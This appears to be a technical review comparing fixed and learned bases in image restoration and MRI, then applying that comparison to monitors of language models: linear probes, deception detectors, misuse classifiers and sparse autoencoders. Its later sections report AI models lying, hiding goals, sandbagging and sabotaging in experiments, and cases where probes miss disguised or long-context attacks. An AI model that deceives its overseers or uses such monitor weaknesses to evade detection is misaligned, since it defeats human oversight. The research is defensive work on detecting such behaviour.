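The choice of two-dimensional transform mattered little in BM3D. When Dabov and colleagues replaced the transform with an orthonormal basis of one constant atom and otherwise random ones, quality fell by only 0.1 to 0.4 dB. Along the stack of grouped blocks, a basis of this kind did as well as the structured transforms that also had a constant atom. Most of BM3D's strength thus came from grouping similar blocks. Someone who compared BM3D only with K-SVD could easily have credited the cosine and wavelet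 atoms instead.

Mairal and colleagues added the missing combination of grouping and a trained dictionary. Sparse codes can be unstable, so two similar patches may use different atoms and come out looking different. The new method makes similar patches share the same atoms. It matched BM3D at moderate noise and beat it by 0.19 dB at a noise level of 50. On BSD68, a standard set of 68 test photographs, *Trainable Non-Local Sparse Models for Image Restoration* lists 28.71 dB for this method and 28.57 for BM3D at a noise level of 25. Training thus added a little to grouping, but the combined method was slow. With settings chosen for quality, it took 220 seconds on a 256×256 image, using a faster processor than the BM3D test. Faster settings cut this to 21 seconds and lowered the result by only 0.05 dB.

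The same experiments qualify the earlier finding that a general dictionary gains little over cosines. Mairal and colleagues trained a general dictionary on 20 million patches from 10,000 photographs, 200 times as many patches as Elad and Aharon had used. Without adapting to the test image, it averaged 29.18 dB at a noise level of 25, slightly above K-SVD trained on the noisy image itself. It also beat K-SVD at the other six noise levels. It had more atoms and larger patches too, so the extra data may not explain the whole improvement, but a poor result from a general dictionary may partly reflect too little training data.

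Neural networks trained on pairs of noisy and clean images have since overtaken both BM3D and these dictionaries.

### Tuning wavelets as carefully as a network

An MRI scanner measures an image's Fourier coefficients, the weights of the waves that add up to the image. Measuring all of them is slow, so a faster scan skips some and leaves software to reconstruct the image. Many images fit the remaining measurements. A classical approach, compressed sensing, looks for one with a sparse description by minimising

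½‖y − Ex‖² + Σₗ λₗ‖Wₗx‖₁.

Here x is the image, y the measurements, E the known process that turns an image into measurements, and each Wₗ a fixed wavelet transform. The solver alternates between fitting the image to the measurements and shrinking the wavelet coefficients.

Researchers comparing ℓ1-wavelet compressed sensing with neural networks usually set two or three of its parameters by hand but train hundreds of thousands in the network. In *Revisiting ℓ1-wavelet compressed sensing MRI in the era of deep learning*, Gu, Yaman and colleagues (2022) tuned the wavelet method with the same tools as the network. They fixed the solver at ten iterations, treated each iteration as a network layer, and used gradient descent to choose the parameters that best reproduced complete scans.

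The wavelets themselves stayed fixed. Gu and colleagues used four wavelet transforms, each with 14 sub-bands, which are groups of coefficients for particular scales and orientations. Each sub-band had its own threshold, and each transform had two solver parameters, making 4 × (14 + 2) = 64 parameters. A second stage used the first reconstruction to set new weights on the coefficients, so that large ones shrank less. This stage had another 64 parameters, for a total of 128.

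The comparison network ran the same ten iterations but replaced the wavelet shrinkage with a convolutional network, with 592,130 parameters in total. For each of two types of knee scan, Gu and colleagues trained both methods on 300 image slices from ten people, keeping about a quarter of the measurements. They tested both on 786 slices from ten other people.

| | Hand-tuned wavelets | Optimised wavelets | Network |
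|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | None | 128 | 592,130 |
| Median PSNR (dB) | 36.52 | 37.91 | 38.74 |
| Median structural similarity (1 is identical) | 0.919 | 0.932 | 0.942 |
| Median blur (lower is sharper) | 0.333 | 0.328 | 0.320 |
| Radiologist's mean noise score (1 is best, 4 worst) | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.20 |
| Radiologist's mean artefact score (1 is best, 4 worst) | 2.80 | 2.60 | 2.25 |

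The network outperformed hand-tuned wavelets by 2.22 dB, and optimisation closed 1.39 dB (63%) of that gap. Some of this improvement came from using four wavelet transforms instead of one and adding separate thresholds and a second stage, rather than from tuning. These additions all drew on standard wavelet methods, and none required learning new atoms.

Gu and colleagues describe the optimised wavelets as within 1% of the network on quality measures. This understates the remaining gap, because decibels are logarithmic. A difference of 0.83 dB corresponds to about 17% less squared error.

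A radiologist also favoured the network. The radiologist scored the images in random order without knowing which method had produced them. Artefact scores for the network and optimised wavelets did not differ statistically significantly, but there were only 20 scores per method. When asked to name the best reconstruction for each person, the radiologist chose the network's all ten times. The four-point scale was probably too coarse to reflect the differences the radiologist could see.

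The network performed better, but comparing it with hand-tuned wavelets would have exaggerated its advantage. Testing a sparse autoencoder against a carelessly trained probe could exaggerate the autoencoder's advantage in the same way.

How well fixed wavelets work also depends on how the scanner skips measurements. In the knee experiment, the scanner skipped them at random, which spreads errors over the image like noise, so shrinking small coefficients removes much of the damage. Skipping at regular intervals instead produces ghost copies of the anatomy, and their wavelet coefficients can be as sparse as those of the anatomy. *Accelerated MRI with Deep Linear Convolutional Transform Learning* (Gu, Yaman and colleagues, 2022) tested regular skipping and found ghosting in the wavelet reconstructions.

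Gu and colleagues then learned the linear transforms too, training them end to end to reproduce complete scans. This raised the number of parameters to 136,154. The learned transforms removed most of the artefacts and came within 0.015 of the network in structural similarity. FRIST, an older method that learns a transform to make images sparse, left visible blurring. As with dictionaries, learning worked best when the training objective matched the task.

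### Are learned reconstructions less stable?

Average quality may hide rare but serious errors. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI* (2020), Antun, Renna and colleagues tested six networks for MRI and other kinds of imaging. They searched for tiny changes to the input that would cause large errors in the output, and found almost invisible ones that produced severe artefacts. They also added small details to images, such as letters and symbols, to imitate a feature absent from the training data, such as a tumour. Some networks blurred or removed these details. Some did worse when given more measurements than in training. Compressed sensing with fixed transforms was much more stable in these tests.

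A change to the input designed to mislead one method may not mislead another, so a fair test has to attack each method separately. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel did this in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021) and found small harmful changes for classical wavelet reconstruction as well as for trained networks. When they moved the methods to new kinds of data, for example from knee scans to brain scans, wavelet methods tuned on the original data lost about as much quality as the networks did. The methods with the best overall quality also recovered small details best, contrary to the fear that networks improve average quality by sacrificing rare features.

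The reply undermines the claim that fixed atoms make a method robust. A wavelet method still has thresholds that someone chose for particular data, and its reconstruction can still change sharply when the measurements change a little. The remaining advantage is in analysis. Gu and colleagues point out that wavelet reconstruction solves a convex problem, in which every local minimum is global, and that this may make its stability easier to characterise.

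### Where learned MRI reconstruction stands now

Learned methods now produce better MRI images than fixed wavelets do. *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* (Heckel, Jacob et al., 2024) reports that networks trained end to end took the top places in both the 2020 fastMRI challenge and the 2024 CMRxRecon challenge. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (Çukur, Dar et al., 2025) reports that deep learning has substantially improved image quality and scan speed. As of 2026, the large scanner makers, including GE, Siemens and Philips, sell learned reconstruction.

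Some of the best networks still contain a fixed part. They repeat a step of the form

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηₜAᴴ(Axₜ − y) + CNNₜ(xₜ),

where A is the known measurement process, called E above, and Aᴴ is its conjugate transpose. The middle term pulls the image towards the scanner's measurements, and the convolutional network CNNₜ removes noise and artefacts. Designers take the Fourier transform from physics, where a formula is available, and use training for the appearance of anatomy, where no formula is adequate. An early network called AUTOMAP instead learned the whole mapping from measurements to image.

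The reliability of trained networks remains a concern. In Çukur and colleagues' comparison of reconstructions of one brain scan, a supervised network suppressed artefacts best but added a few subtle features of its own. Reconstructions therefore need to be checked for invented details even when their average error is lower. Çukur and colleagues also warn that networks may transfer poorly between scanners or parts of the body, and that priors hidden in a network's weights complicate clinical validation.

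### What image and video formats adopted

Compression formats were much slower to adopt learned transforms. The 1992 JPEG standard uses the cosine transform, and later video standards kept it or used close integer approximations. JPEG2000 switched to wavelets, which are also fixed.

Speed was one reason to use the cosine transform instead of a trained matrix. Applying an arbitrary 64×64 matrix to an 8×8 block takes 4,096 multiplications. The two-dimensional cosine transform can process rows and columns separately, which takes 1,024, and fast algorithms reduce this further. A trained matrix generally lacks the structure that makes these reductions possible.

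The decoder also needs the same atoms as the encoder. If each image had its own dictionary, the file would have to include it. A K-SVD dictionary with 256 atoms of 64 pixels contains 16,384 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes at one byte each. A 256×256 image compressed to 0.7 bits per pixel takes under 6 kilobytes, so the dictionary would be almost three times as large as the compressed image. Denoising doesn't have this problem because the program can discard the dictionary when it finishes.

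A dictionary trained in advance can be stored in every decoder, as in the passport-photograph system. H.266/VVC, a video standard completed in 2020, does this on a small scale. Its encoder predicts a block from neighbouring pixels and stores only the prediction error. When the prediction follows a diagonal direction, the error often has diagonal structure too, which transforms of rows and columns describe poorly. VVC can therefore apply a second, trained transform to the lowest-frequency coefficients from the row and column transform.

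The engineers trained these second transforms offline and froze their values in the standard. Eight of the 16 matrices are for small blocks and take 16 coefficients, and the other eight are for larger blocks and take up to 48. Each produces at most 16 outputs. Together they contain 8 × 16 × 16 + 8 × 48 × 16 = 8,192 numbers, or 8 kilobytes. The direction of prediction, which the decoder already has, narrows the choice to two matrices, and the encoder signals which one to use, if any. This resembles Elad and Aharon's proposal to switch between several dictionaries according to content, except that the trained matrices only refine the output of the cosine transform.

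JPEG AI, an international standard since 2025, uses one neural network to turn an image into a compact set of numbers and another to turn these back into pixels. Decoding takes thousands of multiplications per pixel, compared with 16 for the row-and-column cosine transform, so the format depends on hardware that suits neural networks. Its developers can train the networks once for all the images that anyone later compresses.

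JPEG AI still needs a shared decoder, so its standard keeps the decoding networks fixed. Someone could retrain the encoder and keep using existing decoders, as long as they could decode the new encoder's output. Retraining only the decoder could make old files unreadable, because the same stored numbers would then decode to different image content.

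## Building a monitor on a fixed basis

A learned dictionary is worth the added effort only if it outperforms a well-built probe on raw activations, just as the MRI network had to outperform well-tuned wavelets.

### Training a probe

The builder first chooses a layer. Most probes read the middle of the model or somewhat later, since the last layers mostly reflect the prediction of the next token. A common rule is to train a probe on every layer and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this rule to eight existing probes. For two of them, it selected layers 4 and 5 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. They instead chose the layers for those two by performance on a separate set of role-play dialogues, which gave layers 22 and 36. An early layer can be enough to separate training examples that differ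 by as little as one word of the prompt, so the validation examples should be of a different kind from the training examples.

A probe can also read several layers at once if their activations are joined into one longer vector. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that combining four layers between 60% and 85% of the way through the model detected hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) with an AUROC 0.017 higher than any single layer.

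The labelled examples largely decide what the probe detects. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a set of 163,016 transcripts for training lie detectors. They define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. Since a model's beliefs are hard to establish, they used cases where the truth is clear from the transcript or common knowledge, such as a reply that contradicts an earlier tool result.

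Most of Hollinsworth and colleagues' transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The first answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be true or false, and all four combinations occur. "Yes" is a lie only after a false answer, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting the word "yes". They also balanced the labels and controlled for length and number of messages. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

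A misuse monitor needs harmless examples that resemble attacks. Without them, a probe could learn to detect the subject of cybersecurity rather than misuse. Kramár and colleagues had security experts collect such examples, including a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw.

Next comes pooling over tokens. Between the mean and the maximum lies the exponential moving average, which updates a running value eⱼ from each token's score sⱼ:

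eⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)eⱼ₋₁.

The monitor takes the highest value of e. With α = ½, a single score of 4 among zeros raises e to 2, and three in a row raise it to 3.5, so sustained high scores count for more than an isolated one. The monitor needs to store only one number between tokens. An attention probe instead uses a second trained vector to learn which tokens to weight heavily.

The builder then fits the weights. Ridge-penalised logistic regression minimises

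Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−ℓᵢsᵢ)) + λ‖w‖²,

where sᵢ is the pooled score w·xᵢ + b of example i, and ℓᵢ is +1 for a bad case and −1 for a harmless one. The penalty is necessary because activations have thousands of coordinates. With fewer examples than coordinates, some direction will usually separate the two groups perfectly even if the labels are random. The builder tries several values of λ and keeps the one that works best on held-out data.

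An even simpler probe subtracts the mean activation of the honest examples from the mean of the deceptive ones and uses the difference as w. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses this "mass-mean" probe as a baseline. It also describes a check for a probe that fails on new data, which is to train a fresh probe on half of that data and test it on the other half. If the fresh probe works, the activations contain the information and the problem was the original training examples.

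Non-linear probes also depend on their random starting weights. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 copies of each design and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. Across designs, the selected copy's test loss was a median of only 0.003 lower than a typical copy's, whereas replacing a mean-pooled linear probe with the best design lowered test loss by 0.039.

The last step is to set the threshold on harmless traffic not used in training. For a false-positive rate of α, the number of false alarms in a sample of n cases varies by about √(nα). For α = 0.1%, a sample of 25,000 produces about 25 false alarms, give or take 5, but a sample of 1,000 produces about one, give or take one, which is too few to set a threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated Anthropic's classifiers to a false-positive rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection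 of chatbot conversations.

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of several error rates. The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, the rate of missed attacks 5, and the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions 2. These weights reflect how rare attacks are and make explicit a trade-off that a fixed false-positive rate hides.

### When the choice of coordinates matters

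If a builder replaces each activation x with z = Bx, where B is an invertible matrix, a linear probe with weights w on x gives the same scores as one with weights v = (B⁻¹)ᵀw on z. Without a penalty on the weights, the training loss depends on them only through the scores, so the lowest achievable loss is the same in both sets of coordinates. If only one probe achieves that loss, training to the minimum in either set of coordinates gives each activation the same score, even outside the training set.

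A ridge penalty adds λ‖w‖² in the old coordinates and λ‖v‖² in the new ones. Since w = Bᵀv,

‖w‖² = vᵀBBᵀv.

If B is a rotation, with or without a reflection, BBᵀ is the identity matrix, so ‖w‖² = ‖v‖² and the two training problems are again the same. A full cosine transform and a full set of principal components are both of this kind, so applying either one before fitting a ridge probe does not change the probe's predictions.

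Stretching the coordinates changes a ridge probe. If B multiplies one coordinate by ten, a weight a tenth as large has the same effect on the score and incurs a hundredth of the penalty, so the probe will rely more on that coordinate. Builders often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting. This stretches the data along the current axes, so rotating the data first can change the result.

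Sparsity penalties can change even when the basis is only rotated. The absolute values of the weight vector (1, 0) sum to 1. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), and the sum rises to about 1.41. A penalty on this sum therefore favours directions that line up with the axes.

Thresholding individual coordinates has a similar effect. Suppose a program sets every coordinate below 2.5 to zero. It leaves the signal (3, 0) unchanged. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the same signal is (2.12, 2.12), and the program sets both coordinates to zero. A linear probe with weights (1, 0) gives the original signal a score of 3. If its weights are rotated too, it gives the rotated signal a score of 2.12 × 0.71 + 2.12 × 0.71, which is also 3 apart from rounding. Image denoisers threshold their coefficients, so the choice of transform could affect their output, while it would not affect the score of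 a linear probe whose weights are rotated to match.

More elaborate probes often don't depend on the basis either. A probe with a hidden layer first multiplies the activation by a learned matrix A, and AB⁻¹ would give the same result on z. The probe then applies thresholds along these learned directions. Training can still introduce some dependence. Kramár and colleagues used AdamW, which scales the steps for each weight separately, so the probe it finds can vary somewhat with the coordinates.

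For most probes, then, raw coordinates, a full cosine transform and full principal components are nearly equivalent. The choice matters when the builder keeps only some of the coordinates, thresholds them, or wants to interpret them one at a time.

### Neurons

It makes sense to read neurons one at a time because an MLP applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately. Rotating the neurons' values before this step would therefore change what the model computes. Researchers call such coordinates a privileged basis. The MLP's output doesn't go through a step like this, so there isn't the same reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful.

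Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much this difference matters. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of internal units that account for a behaviour. The behaviour was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example preferring "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They scored each unit's influence on this preference, kept the k most influential units, and replaced all other units of that type with their average values. If m is the size of the model's preference for the correct verb, a circuit's faithfulness is

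(m with the circuit − m with no units) / (m with the whole model − m with no units).

A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 preserves the full preference. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. Earlier studies had used the output coordinates as their "neuron" baseline, which made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look better. The remaining gap between neurons and SAE features closed when Arora and colleagues switched to a more accurate way of scoring influence. About 200 neurons then gave almost perfect faithfulness, and the circuits were about as sparse as those built from SAE features.

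So part of the SAE's apparent advantage came from a weak baseline, as in the MRI experiments. But grammatical number is a simple, common property, and a small circuit for it does not guarantee a small circuit for deception. Individual neurons in a small circuit may also have more than one meaning.

The standard view used to be that neurons lack such meanings, and Anthropic (2023) wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, revisit this conclusion by examining what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. Its inputs seem to mix unrelated subjects, but its output is consistent.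 In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

This is more useful for explaining a model than for monitoring one. A monitor needs a neuron that responds only to specific inputs, and a neuron with a consistent output can still respond to unrelated inputs. For example, a monitor that watched the "John" neuron for signs of password cracking would also flag questions about the Bible.

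Cammarata goes further and argues that networks can be understood without untangling. Researchers who first studied the image model InceptionV1 found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, make 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function if their positive and negative activations are counted separately.

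*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that few neurons matter at any one token. When they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in one model's active experts, the parts of each layer selected for a given token, the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in loss in 23 models and got more mixed results. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

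These averages may provide little information about the cases that matter for safety. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that a main reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate problems in new and unexpected situations. Neurons that are easy to describe on ordinary text could still behave differently in those situations.

In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without using labelled examples and tested how well they detected harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Single neurons are therefore most useful when nobody has labelled examples yet. Once labels exist, a linear probe can combine all of a layer's neurons. This probe can reproduce any linear probe on the MLP's output, because that output is a weighted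 sum of the neurons' fixed vectors.

### Principal components

Using a full set of principal components does not change a ridge probe's predictions, so builders keep only the few components with the largest variance. The probe then has fewer weights to fit from a small labelled set. However, discarding the other components may remove the direction that separates lies from honest replies, as may using a dictionary trained for reconstruction.

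Ridge regression also favours high-variance principal components, but it shrinks low-variance ones instead of deleting them. When the loss is squared error, the penalty multiplies the fit along a principal component by s²/(s² + λ), where s² is the sum of the squared values along that component. With λ = 1, a component with s² = 100 keeps 99% of its fitted weight and one with s² = 1 keeps half. More labelled data raise s² for every component, so a weak but useful direction can recover unless the builder has deleted it.

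Choosing examples carefully reduces the problem. Zou and colleagues run the model on the same true statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be untruthful. They take the difference between the two activations at each token and find the principal components of these differences. The topic largely cancels out because both versions share it. The differences still include everything else the instructions change, including whether the statement obeys the instruction.

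### Frequencies across tokens and layers

Tokens and layers have a natural order, unlike the coordinates within one activation. Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020) applied a cosine transform to each neuron's sequence of values across a text. The slowly varying components helped classify a document's topic, and the rapidly varying ones helped identify parts of speech.

Ordinary pooling already makes use of this idea. The lowest-frequency cosine atom is constant, so averaging over tokens keeps that component and discards the rest. A rolling average over ten tokens is the inner product with a short, flat atom, the building block of Haar wavelets. And a filter with weights cⱼ can act on the scores instead of the activations, since

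Σⱼ cⱼ(w·xⱼ) = w·(Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ).

A monitor with a linear probe can compute one score per token and check the resulting sequence of scores for slow or sudden changes, so it never needs to transform thousands of coordinates.

In *LLM Hallucination Detection*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) instead apply a Fourier transform across layers. At the end of an answer, they record four vectors from each layer. For the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a sequence of 128 values for each coordinate. They transform each sequence, ignore its constant component, and keep the amplitude of the strongest remaining frequency. A small neural network trained on labelled answers then classifies the list of amplitudes.

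On four sets of questions, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.807 to 0.867 for Llama and from 0.825 to 0.947 for Qwen-2.5-7B. It beat the best competing method on every set, by 0.012 to 0.226. But none of the competing methods was a supervised probe on raw activations, so the advantage may come from the labels rather than the frequencies. Li and colleagues also tested a version without the Fourier transform. It did worse, but it kept only the largest value of each coordinate across layers, which is a weak substitute for the full sequence.

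The Fourier transform is invertible, so it cannot help a linear probe that reads all the layers. The non-linear step, choosing the largest amplitude, discards a good deal of information. Flipping a coordinate's sign in every layer leaves its amplitude unchanged, so this step loses any distinction between true and false that depends on the sign. *PARALLAX* includes a better control for another method, which is based on changes between layers. It tests the same layers joined together without the differences, which isolates what the differences add. Frequency features are a weak reason to abandon raw activations until someone tests them against a similar control.

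### Deception probes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested linear probes on strategic deception, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. They trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B with two simple sets of examples, one with instructions to be honest or dishonest and one with role-play stories in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive. Their main probe had AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to a 1% false-positive rate on unrelated chat, it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. They still considered this insufficient for a robust defence.

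The later stress test by von Klinski and colleagues supports their caution. It uses false personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and questions on which the persona contradicts known facts. In the basic test, the true answers follow an ordinary assistant prompt and the false answers follow a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. A second version puts both answers after the same persona prompt. In a third test, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is true but breaks the formatting instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it.

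The table gives the AUROC of six linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B. An AUROC of 1 means that the probe ranks every true answer as more truthful than every false one. The probes in the first two rows are by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

| Training examples | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | True answer breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
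| Role-play stories | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Honest or untruthful instructions, with principal components | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts plus instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probes in the first and third rows use nearly the same training data. Neither passes the third test, but the one based on principal components holds up much better under a shared prompt. The probes also differ in layer and in the wording of their instructions, so the method may not be the reason.

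An AUROC far below 0.5 means that a probe ranks the answers backwards. Reversing the follow-up probe would raise its AUROC from 0.328 to 0.672 under the shared prompt, but lower it from 0.901 to 0.099 in the basic test. These probes probably detect disobedience in part, because lying and breaking the usual rules go together in their training data. The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. It uses the same raw activations and a linear classifier, but its training set includes examples in which the system prompt demands a false answer, and this change fixed what had looked like a limit of linear probes.

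The third test resembles the examples this probe was trained on, so the probe's perfect score there is unsurprising. The persona results are stronger evidence. Other confounders probably remain, because on the newer model Gemma 4, the follow-up probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for specific confounders but had an AUROC of 0.171 under the shared persona prompt.

The persona tests also depend on how lying is defined. A flat-earther persona that denies the Earth is round is not strategically deceiving anyone, but von Klinski and colleagues count the denial as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant and still gives the user false information.

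Hollinsworth and colleagues found a related problem. They trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. Their probe recognised the false denials to enterprise customers with an AUROC of 0.997. When free users asked about the same hidden goal, it caught only 2% of the denials at a 2% false-positive rate. They suggest that the model's persona for free users may not "believe" that it has the goal. An auditor who questions the model in the wrong setting could therefore miss the hidden goal, even with a probe that works well in another setting.

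Their main test used AI agents in SHADE-Arena, where an agent has a harmless main task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After every tool call, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the reply. The monitor's score is the difference between the probe's outputs for "Yes." and "No.". If a long transcript full of code raises both outputs by 3, the difference stays the same.

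The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On BashArena, a larger collection of tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference was much bigger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate on the agent Qwen3.5-397B, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps in the sabotage phase than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3.

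The probe with this advantage combines six layers and uses the way activations vary together across tokens, so it is more complex than a simple linear probe. On most of the larger models, all four designs, including an average of single-layer linear probes, had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another. On Kimi K3, however, the linear version reached only 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the two designs that combine layers and tokens. Adding training examples kept improving results up to the full set of about 153,000.

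These results are less conclusive for deployment because the thresholds came from the same test data, the agents were following explicit instructions to sabotage, and the false-positive rate applies to single steps, so false alarms would add up over a long run. On the tests with hidden goals, simply comparing the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying a lie worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

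### Probes in production

The Gemini probes illustrate how a monitor that seemed adequate can fail when its input changes. Kramár and colleagues trained them on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, with an attack somewhere in a large amount of code. The table compares four of their probes with a language-model classifier, each at one threshold.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Rewritten attacks missed |
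|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear, moving average and maximum | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention in ten-token windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

In prompts this long, taking the mean dilutes the signal from an attack to almost nothing. Taking the maximum of a moving average catches the attack, but that probe also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The windowed attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, mostly avoids both problems without being trained on long prompts. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

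Changing only the pooling rule cut the miss rate on long prompts from 99.1% to 1.7%, so differences in pooling can easily be mistaken for differences between bases. Better pooling doesn't solve everything. In the cases in the last column, a language model disguised each attack as part of a story, and the selected probe missed twice as many attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

Anthropic's probe is a linear classifier on the activations of every layer. It scores a reply while the model is still writing it, to detect exchanges that give detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The labels are awkward to use for this because each one covers a whole exchange, and the first part of a harmful exchange may be innocent.

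Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens to get a score zₜ at each position t, then weighting that position in the training loss in proportion to exp(zₜ). If the averaged scores are −4, −4 and 3, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight. The loss therefore barely penalizes the probe for rating the beginning of a harmful exchange as harmless, while in a harmless exchange nearly the whole penalty comes from the false alarm at the end. Each technique improved robustness on its own, and the two together worked best.

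They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get around the safeguards. At a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The full probe performed about as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. Unlike in the lie-detection experiments, using more than about a quarter of the training data did not improve the probe further, possibly because its training data were closer to its task.

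Such a probe takes little compute to run. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

In the full system, the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a language-model classifier. The final decision uses a weighted average of both scores. Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The screening used 3.5% as much compute as Anthropic's previous system.

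People then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, and no single method that extracted detailed answers to all eight target questions. Averaging the two scores works well partly because the probe and the language-model classifier tend to make different mistakes. They agreed less on how to rank attack attempts than two language-model classifiers did, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data.

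## Building a monitor on a learned dictionary, and what it costs

A probe on raw activations needs a layer, labelled examples and a threshold. A monitor on a learned dictionary needs all of these and the dictionary itself. Training the dictionary requires no labels, but it takes far more activations than training a probe.

### Training the autoencoder

The builder runs the model on a large collection of text and records its activations at one layer. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) did this for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, using text like the models' pretraining data. They shuffled the activations and rescaled them to a mean squared length of 1. Activations can be many times longer in one layer than in another, so without rescaling, each layer would need its own training settings.

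The SAE then learns two functions. The encoder turns an activation x into feature values f(x), and the decoder turns these back into an approximation x̂:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are the atoms, which training keeps at length one. The rule σ sets most feature values to zero. The first SAEs for language models used ReLU, which removes only negative values, and minimised

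‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁,

where the second term penalises the sum of the feature values.

This penalty makes the code sparse, but it also makes the remaining values too small. If only one feature is present, with strength s, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 2 gets a value of 1.5. Lieberum and colleagues instead penalise ‖f(x)‖₀, the number of non-zero features. Each non-zero feature then adds λ to the loss, whatever its size, so the best value is the full strength s if s² is greater than λ, and zero otherwise. Their activation rule, JumpReLU, likewise leaves values above a trained threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

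| Rule | Values it keeps | Result for −0.5, 0.4, 1.1 and 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | All positive values | 0, 0.4, 1.1, 2.0 |
| TopK, with K = 1 | The K largest | 0, 0, 0, 2.0 |
| JumpReLU, with thresholds of 1 | Those above the feature's own threshold | 0, 0, 1.1, 2.0 |

TopK makes sparsity easy to control, but it can hide a feature that a monitor needs. If the third value in the table belongs to a feature for attacks, TopK sets it to zero because an unrelated feature is stronger. JumpReLU applies a separate threshold to each feature, so the number of active features can vary between tokens. Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU because it gives a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

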